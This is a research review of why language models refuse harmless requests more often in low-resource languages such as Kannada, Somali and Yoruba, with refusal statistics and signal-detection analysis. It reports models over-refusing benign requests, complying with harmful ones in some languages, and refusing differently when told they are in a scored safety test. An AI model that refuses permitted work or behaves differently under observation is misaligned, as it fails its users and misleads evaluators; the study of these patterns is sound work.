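# Do language models refuse more in low-resource languages out of caution, or because their safety training generalises badly?

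## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to answer ordinary requests and to decline harmful ones. Models also decline some harmless requests by mistake, and they do this more often in some languages than in others.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in English how to kill a Python process, which is the usual programmer's term for stopping a running program, and the chatbot gives the command. The same person then asks in Kannada, a language with tens of millions of speakers in southern India, and the chatbot replies that it cannot help with violence. This exchange is invented, but Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They gave Google's open model Gemma-3-27B the same 200 harmless prompts in both languages, and it refused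 1.0% of them in English and 14.5% in Kannada.

The difference could have several causes. The model may have reacted to a violent-sounding word and ignored the sentence around it. It may have misread the Kannada, or been unsure of its reading and refused to be safe. A separate filter between the user and the model could also have blocked the request. The reply looks much the same in all these cases, so reading it isn't enough to identify the cause. What developers should do depends on the cause. If the extra refusals are a sensible response to uncertainty, training them away would make a model more reckless in the languages it handles worst. If they are a defect, speakers of those languages are getting a worse product for no benefit.

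### How safety training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its knowledge of languages and the world, but doesn't make it refuse requests reliably. Reliable refusal comes from later fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples.

Some of these examples are demonstrations, which pair a request with a good reply that training makes more likely. Others are preferences, which consist of two replies to one request, with the better one marked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's choices between replies to train a second model to score them, then trains the language model to write replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises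 its own drafts against written principles, which produces pairs with less human labour.

The dataset in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) covers twelve European languages. Each example pairs a preferred reply that refuses a dangerous question with a rejected reply that is meant to answer it. Training on such pairs alone rewards only refusal, so developers also need harmless requests that the model should answer.

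The most useful harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, make them from templates. They cut the dangerous phrase out of a harmful prompt, translate the rest, and fill the gap with either a harmful phrase or an innocent one. The two prompts share the rest of their wording, so a model trained on both has to attend to the phrase that fills the gap. Deciding which prompts are harmless is difficult, though. When fluent speakers with safety expertise checked the results, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some of the "benign refusals" that researchers count therefore probably involve requests that a careful person would also have questioned.

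Most of this material is in English. Garg and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey, say that English often makes up more than 90% of both pre-training and fine-tuning data. Safety research also focuses on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from one family of language-technology conferences and found that English-only safety papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Of the 24 leading models they examined that had a published system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports described multilingual safety training and testing. Those counts are from May 2025, and developers may well do more than they publish. Developers who do report such work tend to cover only a few languages. Cohere, for example, tested both safety and over-refusal in nine "priority languages"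 in *Command A* (2025).

The imbalance has practical causes. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that native speakers are slow and expensive to recruit for such unpleasant work, and that people who test models by hand for weaknesses rarely cover low-resource languages at scale. Machine translation is cheap but keeps English references that mean little elsewhere. Capable models also often refuse to translate or write harmful text, even when the purpose is to make another model safer. Garg and colleagues, for example, dropped one harmful prompt from all six of their languages because the translating model declined to put it into Hindi.

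When a model's safety training includes few or no examples in a language, its behaviour in that language depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour trained in one language carries over to another. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that this transfer is unreliable.

### What makes a language low-resource

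A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Developers rarely publish the mix of languages they train on, so researchers often use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a stand-in. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Their low-resource group is Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Hindi, Arabic, Korean and Thai are medium-resource.

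An older scheme, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts languages into six classes. It is based on how much unlabelled text each language has, measured by Wikipedia pages, and how many labelled datasets it has in two large catalogues.

| Class | Name given by Joshi and colleagues | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
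| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Neither scheme measures how many people speak a language. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers twelve South Asian languages with over 1.2 billion speakers in total, but still describes them as comparatively low-resource because digital text, labelled data and safety tests are scarce.

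The two schemes also disagree about some languages, such as Korean, which is near the top of one and in the middle of the other. The medical benchmark *HealMed* (2026) follows the Joshi classes and groups Thai with Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource. Yet on its fixed-answer questions, models lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy in Thai compared with English, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese. In Zulu they lost 28.9 points. The label therefore describes a tendency, and any average over "low-resource languages" depends heavily on which languages are in it. Such an average is also a poor guide to most of the world's languages, because Swahili and Amharic, which represent the bottom tier in the work of Aziz and colleagues, are class 2 languages, and about 97% of languages are in the two classes below that.

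### Refusing, abstaining and hedging

A refusal is an explicit statement by the model that it will not help with a request. The reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" may mean that the model has treated the request as harmful, as in the invented Python case. It may also mean that the model has abstained, declining because its answer would probably be wrong, as a pharmacist might when asked about an unfamiliar drug. Safety training is mainly about identifying harmful requests. Abstention depends on detecting when an answer is likely to be wrong, and a model could be good at either and bad at the other.

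A model hedges when it answers but signals doubt, for instance by saying "I am not sure" or by advising the user to consult an expert. A hedge is at most a small inconvenience to someone asking a harmless question, and may be useful, but it may do nothing to make the answer to a harmful question safer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that models working in Telugu, Swahili and several other languages attached warnings and then sometimes gave part of the harmful instructions.

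Researchers define refusal differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. *HealMed* counts a refusal only where the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. Garg and colleagues also count replies that offer a safe alternative. The instructions for human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) define a refusal as any response that does not provide the requested information. Read literally, that includes a garbled paragraph about something else. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, labels such off-target text separately as deflection. *AfriGuard* (2026) instructs its graders to give a low safety mark to a reply that avoids harm only because it is incoherent.

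Clarifying questions cause a similar problem, because standard evaluations often score them as refusals (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*). Asking what the user meant is arguably the best response to an unclear sentence in a language the model reads poorly, so this scoring penalises a model for behaving well.

### Three marks of principled caution

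Principled caution means refusing or hedging more because the model is uncertain and an error would have serious consequences, and only as much as those two conditions justify. An experimenter can't identify this reason from a single reply, but can look for three patterns it should produce across many replies.

If a model refuses out of caution, its refusals should rise with its uncertainty about each request. The language of a request is only a rough guide to that uncertainty. A model will answer some questions in Kannada correctly and get others wrong, and a cautious model mostly refuses the ones it would get wrong. If it refuses both kinds equally often, it is reacting to Kannada, and its uncertainty has little to do with the refusals.

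Refusals that come from caution should also be more common where a wrong answer would do more harm. If a model's uncertainty is the same about a child's dose of paracetamol and the year a film came out, there is far more reason to refuse the question about the dose. How much more depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with no answer. If the extra refusals in low-resource languages were just as common for film trivia as for medicine, it would be hard to call them caution.

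The model should also still refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues measure this by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. This requirement rules out refusal that is unrelated to harm, but a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones would easily meet it, despite being annoying to use.

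Extra caution can be more or less selective. In one experiment, Garg and colleagues told four models that they were undergoing a scored safety test. For Qwen3-32B, the odds of refusing a harmful request rose by a factor of 3.45 and the odds of refusing a harmless one by 1.86. For Sarvam-M, a model adapted for Indian languages, the factors were 2.35 and 2.03. Garg and colleagues describe Sarvam-M's response as "generalized caution" rather than selective care.

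### A score and a threshold

A simple picture of refusal helps to distinguish the possible causes. In it, a language model gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses whenever the score is above a threshold. The single sharp threshold is a simplification, but Aziz and colleagues do compute such a score from a model's activations, the numbers passing through its internal layers. They average the activations separately for harmful and harmless requests, take the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one, and measure how far along that direction a new request lies.

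Suppose the scores for harmful and harmless requests each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. Harmful requests average 2 and harmless requests average 0. With the threshold at 1, the model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. This baseline can stand for English. The cases that follow change one thing at a time.

| Case | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Threshold | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity (points) |
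|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| Shifted score | 1 | −1 | 1 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| Lost separation | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| Stricter threshold | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 50% | 48 |

A downward shift in the score makes the model refuse fewer requests of every kind. This could explain why models let harmful requests through in low-resource languages, but not why they refuse more harmless ones. A stricter threshold makes the model refuse more of both, with a steep rise in refusals of harmless requests. Only lost separation makes the model refuse more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones.

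Selectivity by itself would miss some of this. It is 48 points both for the shifted score and for the stricter threshold, although the first model is lax and the second is overbearing. Both refusal rates are necessary. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, turns them into two more informative numbers. Gupta and Tanwisuth apply it to refusal as follows:

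d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the rate on harmless ones. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve; z(84%) is about 1 and z(50%) is 0. d′ is the distance between the two sets of scores, in units of their spread. c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily. At the starting point, d′ is 2 and c is 0. Lost separation cuts d′ to 1 and leaves c at 0. The shifted score moves c to 1 and the stricter threshold moves it to −1, while d′ stays at 2 in both cases.

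*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also defines c as the threshold's position relative to the two means, so c cannot show whether the threshold or the means moved. Had both means risen by 1 with the threshold fixed, the refusal rates would have been 98% and 50%, the same as with the stricter threshold. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that has become stricter from one that rates everything in Kannada as slightly more harmful. Telling them apart requires looking inside the model or testing whether its refusals show the other signs of caution.

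One change can also hide another. If the means are 1.5 and 0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.5, the model still refuses 84% of harmful requests, as it did at the start, but it now also refuses 50% of harmless ones. A safety test with only harmful requests would show no difference between the languages.

In real models, the threshold seems easier to move than the separation. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The average threshold, c, was 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and it shifted in the same direction for all 13 models. The effects on the separation, d′, were smaller and varied from model to model. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not vary the language, so their results don't show whether switching to Kannada acts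 like a change of instructions or damages the separation. Three of the models received only about 30 requests each, too few to say much about them individually.

### Four explanations

Principled caution would mean that the model is less certain of its answers in a low-resource language and declines more often where a mistake would do serious harm. The classifier explanation is that a separate model, which screens requests or replies for danger, gives harmless text in an unfamiliar language too high a risk score and blocks it. If safety training transfers poorly, the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, which the model learned mostly from English examples, is blurred or misplaced in other languages. Finally, the model may have failed to understand the request and produced a reply that only resembles caution.

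## How refusal rates differ across languages

Two 2023 studies, one by Yong, Menghini and Bach and the other by Deng and colleagues, found that GPT-4 and other models of the time complied with harmful requests more often in low-resource languages than in English (recounted in Dahir 2026, *SomaliBench Eval*). The four explanations concern harmless requests, however, and a model could easily refuse fewer requests of both kinds in a low-resource language. Testing the premise that models refuse more in low-resource languages requires each model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, both in English and in the other language. Many studies report only the rates for harmful requests.

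### Five Indian languages and English

In an October 2026 study, Garg and colleagues gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The harmless requests came from a translated collection of everyday instructions, so few of them should have been borderline. Every model received each request five times in each language, each time after a different short note, which produced 47,880 replies. The plainest note described the model only as a helpful assistant, and the others added that someone was logging or testing its replies.

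These are the refusal rates under the plainest note, in per cent, with harmful requests before the slash and harmless ones after it:

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9 / 1.0 | 79.9 / 2.5 | 76.4 / 3.5 | 74.9 / 4.0 | 91.5 / 12.5 | 93.0 / 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 / 1.5 | 76.4 / 3.5 | 70.4 / 4.5 | 64.8 / 5.0 | 66.8 / 5.0 | 63.8 / 6.5 |
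| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 / 2.5 | 78.9 / 7.0 | 78.4 / 7.0 | 59.8 / 9.0 | 64.3 / 15.0 | 65.8 / 11.1 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 / 1.5 | 80.4 / 4.0 | 79.9 / 8.5 | 80.4 / 4.5 | 76.9 / 3.5 | 77.9 / 6.5 |

Every model refused harmless requests more often in every Indian language than in English. Garg and colleagues pooled the five notes and compared the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals). All 20 differences were statistically significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The smallest was for Qwen3-32B in Hindi, where the odds were 2.65 times those in English, and the largest was for Gemma in Kannada, at 19 times. The Gemma figure is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 8 to 48) because the models so rarely refused harmless requests in English (1.5% to 2.8% per model across the five notes).

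Refusals of harmful requests show no such consistent pattern. Ten of the 20 comparisons are significant, with three increases, all for Gemma (in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada), and seven decreases, all for the two Qwen models. Sarvam-M refused harmful requests about as often in every language, which may reflect its adaptation for Indian languages, but it still refused more harmless ones outside English. A safety test that reported only the average over the models would miss these differences, because under the plainest note the models refused 77.8% of harmful requests in English and 75.0% in the Indian languages.

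The extra harmless refusals may therefore have different causes in different models. The two signal-detection numbers, d′ for separation and c for the threshold, make this clearer. Garg and colleagues do not calculate either, but their rates for English and Kannada imply these values:

| Model | d′, English | d′, Kannada | c, English | c, Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.87 | −0.21 |
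| Qwen3-32B | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Sarvam-M | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

For Gemma, the criterion c falls by more than 1 while sensitivity, d′, changes little, which fits either a stricter refusal threshold or higher harmfulness scores for everything in Kannada. For Qwen3-32B, c barely changes and d′ falls by more than a third, so the change is almost entirely a weaker ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The other two models show both kinds of change to some degree.

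These numbers are rough because the English rates are based on only two to five refusals out of 200. If Gemma had refused four harmless English requests instead of two, its English d′ would be 2.6 and the drop would nearly disappear. The drop for Qwen3-32B is more robust, since doubling its three English refusals would still leave d′ at 2.8, well above the 1.9 in Kannada.

Refusals of harmless prompts also tend to be more common in languages with less available text. The average rate across the four models rises from 4.3% in Hindi, which has the most text of the five languages, to 9.0% in Telugu and 9.7% in Kannada. The trend doesn't hold for every model. Sarvam-M refused most often in Bengali and, apart from English, least often in Telugu.

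### The effect of a test notice

One of the five notes announced a scored safety test. Compared with the plainest note, it raised refusal of harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, bringing both to just under 90%. It also raised refusal of harmless requests from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English. In the worst case, Gemma in Kannada, refusal of harmless requests rose from 14.5% to 25.5%, and a shorter version of the note, written like a line of computer settings, raised it to 30%.

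The notice multiplied the odds of refusing a harmless request by 1.72 in English and by between 1.24 and 2.05 in the Indian languages, so its proportional effect was mostly similar. The refusal rate rose by more percentage points in the Indian languages because more harmless requests there were already close to the threshold for refusal.

The notice doesn't make the Kannada harder to read, so the refusals it adds must come from a change in how readily the model refuses, even if misunderstanding explains some of the refusals that occurred without it. A developer who tests a model in Hindi or Tamil under conditions that the model can recognise as a test will probably overestimate both how safe it is and how often it refuses ordinary users. Even without any mention of tests, harmful refusals were 4.6 points higher when a note about logging named an AI safety team as the reader than when the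 stated purpose was service quality.

### How far to trust these figures

All the Indian-language requests are translations from English. Claude Opus translated the harmful requests, which averaged 0.866 out of 1 on an automatic quality check, with little variation between languages. The harmless requests had already been translated by another system, IndicTrans2, and Garg and colleagues did not run the same check on them. If those translations are clumsier, some of the extra refusals may be reactions to sentences that no Kannada speaker would write. Because different systems translated the two sets, the harmful and harmless gaps are not strictly comparable, and this affects every d′ above.

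The Telugu refusal rates are the least reliable. A language model labelled the replies, and a native speaker of each Indian language checked 320 labels in that language. The speakers agreed with at least 92% of the labels in four languages, but with only 79% in Telugu. In all 68 Telugu disagreements, the model had labelled as a refusal what the speaker considered an answer. Four requests accounted for 46 of these disagreements. The high Telugu rates for Gemma and Qwen2.5-72B may therefore be partly due to labelling errors. The Kannada results are better evidence of a large gap, because agreement there was 94%.

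The labelling rules also counted a reply with no substantive help as a refusal, so some confused replies could have been labelled refusals, although unusable replies had a separate label. This is mainly a concern for Qwen2.5-72B, which hit the length limit before finishing 12% to 22% of its replies to harmful requests in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and answered about 10% of the Hindi ones in another language. Gemma rarely did either, and its Kannada refusals are the most numerous of all, so garbled or unfinished output is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

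### Models that are least safe in English

A much larger Stanford study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026), covers only harmful requests. The researchers gave 315 prompts to 61 model configurations in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran each prompt ten times per language and configuration, collecting 1.9 million replies. A configuration is one model at one randomness setting, and the 61 come from 16 models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. A grading model counted a reply as safe if it refused and gave at most general information of no practical use.

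A raw percentage of safe replies mixes several things together. A model may be lax in general, or lax in Swahili, or the prompt may be one that every model finds hard to refuse. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. In their version the "student" is a model configuration, the "question" is a prompt, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

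P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero and approaches 100% for large positive numbers and 0% for large negative ones. The other terms are:

| Term | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | model | how safe the model is in general |
| δ | model and language | how much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | prompt | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
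| γ | language | how much harder the language is for all models |
| τ | prompt and language | extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| α | prompt | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. In this invented example, a model has θ = 2 and faces a prompt with β = 0.5 and α = 1. In English the bracket equals 1.5, so the model gives a safe reply 82% of the time. In Swahili, with δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2, the bracket drops to 1.0 and the probability of a safe reply drops to 73%. If the prompt also has τ = 1 in Swahili, the bracket is zero and the probability falls to 50%.

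γ and τ would be impossible to tell apart without further assumptions, because a difficulty that affects every Swahili prompt could be assigned to γ or spread across the τ values. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ values close to zero. For the other prompts, their estimation method keeps τ near zero unless the data strongly support another value.

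The least safe language varied by model family. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which fits the usual expectation that safety is worst in low-resource languages. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave more unsafe replies in English than in any other language: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. The difference was large for Grok, with 22.0% of replies unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. It involved far fewer replies for DeepSeek, because only about 3% of its replies were unsafe overall.

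The figure of 22 overstates how common the pattern is, because configurations of the same model are hardly independent. When each model is counted once, six of the 16 were least safe in English. The pattern also appeared on a second benchmark, so it isn't specific to one set of prompts. There, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, though eight more of them were from GPT and eight fewer from Grok. Most of the 16 models were small or fast, and newer versions have replaced many of them, so these results are more reliable evidence of what can happen than of how current products behave.

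Grok's higher refusal rate on harmful requests in Bengali could mean that it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better than in English, or that it refuses more of everything. The test can't separate these explanations because it included no harmless requests. Gemma also refused more harmful requests in Kannada than in English, but it refused more harmless ones too.

### Inconsistent replies and the Grok audit

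Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, so they could also measure how consistent the models were. They used entropy, which is zero if all ten replies are safe or all ten are unsafe, 0.47 bits if nine agree, and one bit if they split five to five. Entropy was lowest in English and highest in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, where more prompts also produced a mixture of safe and unsafe replies. Models therefore seem to be near the threshold between safe and unsafe replies more often in low-resource languages.

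The model's decision could vary like this whether or not it has any measure of how well it understood the request, so the variation may not reflect the kind of uncertainty that principled caution needs. A cautious model that detected its own doubt should consistently refuse a dangerous-looking request, not comply on three attempts out of ten. Inconsistency is also a poor sign of an unsafe model, since entropy was higher in the generally safer models (the correlation with θ was 0.59), while Grok tended to fail consistently.

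Grok may have given fewer unsafe replies outside English because it failed to understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using a small GPT model to sort about 200,000 Grok replies into genuine responses and signs of incomprehension. The model classified 2.2% of replies in the three low-resource languages as incomprehension, and about 4% in Javanese. Removing those replies hardly changed the results. In English, 22.3% of the remaining replies were unsafe, compared with 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali.

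The audit rules out the possibility that Grok only looks safer because it produces nonsense or asks for a translation. It can't rule out less visible misunderstanding, because the grading instructions counted every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, even if the model refused because it recognised a single alarming Javanese word. A full audit would need to check how the model interpreted the request.

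Zhang and colleagues also found translation errors in the prompts. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming one up. A model that answered it would be marked as unsafe, and the prompt would appear unusually dangerous in Bengali (its τ was 8.2, among the highest of all). Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found noticeable faults in about 11%. Across all the prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so such errors account for some extreme cases but little of the general pattern.

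The benchmark also includes prompts that appear harmless. A grading model rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. Refusing that question is a mistake, but the benchmark treats every prompt as harmful and so records the refusal as a success. Some of what looks like greater safety in a particular language may therefore be benign refusal.

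### Somali

Refusal rates fall much more steeply outside English in the models Dahir tested. SomaliBench has 100 harmful prompts in English, each paired with a Somali version that Dahir, a native speaker, verified. He gave both versions to four small open models, along with an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A Claude model labelled the replies as refused, complied or unclear (empty, incoherent, off topic or in an unrelated language). Dahir later added 50 harmless Somali prompts and labelled the replies to those himself.

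| Model | Harmful refused, English | Harmful refused, Somali | Harmful answered, Somali | Harmful unclear, Somali | Harmless refused, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 34% |

Refusal of harmful requests falls from 83–100% in English to 5–60% in Somali, but the models don't become correspondingly more helpful to people with bad intentions. Aya answered 17% of the harmful requests in English and 4% in Somali. Of the 30 Somali replies that counted as compliance across all four models, Dahir judged nine coherent, all from Gemma. In most of the other cases, the model had stopped producing usable text. Excluding unclear replies, Gemma and Qwen refused about 86% of the harmful requests.

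Aya refused 34% of harmless Somali requests but only 5% of harmful ones, the oddest result of the four models. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of prompts don't match and different graders labelled them, but a gap in that direction is hard to reconcile with caution about dangerous content. Somali isn't among the 23 languages that Aya officially supports. The other three models refused between 0% and 12% of the harmless requests. Llama's 0% means little, because only 2% of its replies were helpful.

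Dahir ran no harmless English prompts, so SomaliBench can't show how much more often models refuse harmless prompts in Somali than in English. He also wrote or checked the translations, checked the labels and graded the harmless replies alone. He ran three of the four models in a compressed form, which may damage their Somali more than their English. The finding that many replies fell into the unclear category holds despite these problems. A study with only two labels would have had to count those replies as refusals or as compliance, and that choice would have made the model look very safe or very dangerous.

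Gemma may have done best partly because of how it splits up text. Models process words as tokens, which are whole words or fragments. All four models used about 1.1 tokens per English word but between 2.2 and 2.5 per Somali word, with Gemma using the fewest for Somali. Aya used the second fewest yet came last on refusals, so fragmentation can't be the whole reason.

### Four West African languages

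Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that a more capable commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Faruna interprets this order as a sign that refusal weakens as a language's share of the training data shrinks. The order fits that interpretation, but the evidence for the size of the drop is weak.

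Each language has only 14 prompts, so one changed reply moves a rate by about seven points. The English prompts are also blunt, while the others place the request in a local cultural setting, which alone could lower the refusal rate. The program that detected refusals counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained an English phrase such as "I cannot" or was very short, so a longer refusal in Yoruba would have counted as compliance.

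LSR contains no harmless requests. Its published scores for refusal centroid drift also don't match the measure's definition. Faruna defines the measure as 1 minus the ratio of the two refusal rates, which for Igala gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The published value is 0.55, the difference between 90% and 35%, and the values for the other three languages are plain differences too. This doesn't affect the refusal rates themselves, but anyone comparing the drift scores with those of another study would need to recalculate them.

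### Harmless requests to newer models

The models in these studies are mostly small, old or both. Developers publish refusal rates for newer models, but in a form that is hard to use for this question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reports how often six Claude models refused appropriate requests on sensitive subjects. Without a system prompt, the rates ranged from 0.01% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos Preview to 0.59% for Sonnet 5. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat product, Sonnet 5 refused 1.54%.

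Each rate is an average over Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but it still limits how high the rate in any one language could be. If the seven languages had equal numbers of prompts, Sonnet 5 without a system prompt refused at most 4.1% of the Hindi prompts, and only if all its refusals were in Hindi. For Fable 5 the limit is 0.07%. The four open models that Garg and colleagues tested refused between 2.5% and 7.0% of harmless Hindi requests, which were everyday instructions rather than sensitive ones. The prompts are too different for a direct comparison, but a high rate of benign refusal in a medium-resource language is evidently avoidable.

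The card's seven languages include none from Aziz and colleagues' low-resource group and none of the four other Indian languages in the Indic study, so it leaves out the languages where the problem should be worst. The figures also describe the models without the additional safeguards that Anthropic runs in its products. If a separate safety classifier blocked harmless messages in some languages, these rates wouldn't include those blocks.

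Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, refused 0.33% of 300 legitimate requests about elections, but again does not break this figure down by language. Cohere's over-refusal tests are also limited, covering only nine languages.

Even among high-resource languages, models don't always refuse harmless prompts least often in English. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MORBench, a benchmark of 8,400 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in seven high-resource languages. The three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model with a reputation for refusing too much, refused 61%, 33% and 36% of the English prompts, but between 0% and 16% of those in Chinese, Italian, French and Japanese.

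This is the reverse of the Indic result, and part of it may be an artefact. Pan and colleagues generated and selected the prompts separately in each language, so the English ones may just be harder. They also suggest that models are more cautious in languages with little safety training, and point to Llama 2's higher refusal rates in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. Their English figures don't fit that explanation well, because English presumably had the most safety training but has by far the most refusals. A simpler possibility is that Llama 2 learned to over-refuse in English and that this habit only partly transferred to other languages. If so, weak transfer of safety training can lower refusals of benign prompts as well as raise them, depending on how the model behaves in English.

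### The rates side by side

Only the first row of this table gives both kinds of refusal for English and for lower-resource languages. Differences between rows mean little because the studies used different prompts and different definitions of refusal.

| Study | Languages | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, four open models, plainest note | English; Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada | English 72–82%; Indian languages 60–93% | English 1.0–2.5%; Indian languages 2.5–15.0% |
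| Zhang and colleagues, Grok only, safe replies | English; Javanese, Swahili, Bengali | English 78%; the others 85–88% | Not tested |
| Dahir, four small open models | English; Somali | English 83–100%; Somali 5–60% | English not tested; Somali 0–34% |
| Faruna, Gemini 2.5 Flash | English; Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Igala | English about 90%; the others 35–55% | Not tested |
| Anthropic, six Claude models, no system prompt | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | 96–98% harmless replies, all languages together | 0.01–0.59%, all languages together |
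| Pan and colleagues, Llama 2 only | English; Chinese, Italian, French, Japanese | Not tested | English 33–61%; the others 0–16% |

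## Responses that look cautious because the model did not understand

A model that misreads a dangerous request is unlikely to give dangerous help, so its failure to understand can look like caution. On this explanation, much of the caution that researchers record in low-resource languages is incomprehension. Dahir's Somali results point this way, because three of his four models gave mostly unclear replies to harmful requests.

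### How an off-target reply comes to count as safe

Suppose someone asks in Igbo for help with forging an exam certificate, and the model replies with muddled advice on studying. A grader who can choose only between "harmful" and "safe" has to mark the reply "safe". The model then gets the same mark as one that understood the request and declined it.

Confused replies can also be labelled as refusals. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) count a reply as a refusal if it declines, deflects or substitutes a safety warning. This rule probably does little harm in their study, which uses English, Chinese and Spanish, but it could mislabel many confused replies in Igbo or Amharic. Zhou and colleagues note that Shen and colleagues had already measured how often replies were relevant, separately from how often the relevant ones were harmful.

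### Three labels in African languages

*TukaBench* covers English, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa, and has three sets of harmful requests. The first is a translation of 100 requests from an existing English benchmark. The second adapts those 100 to African settings, with local names and institutions. The third has 343 new requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English. These were translated, and native speakers of each language corrected and adapted the translations. The researchers sent every request to the models as written, and GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as compliance, refusal or deflection.

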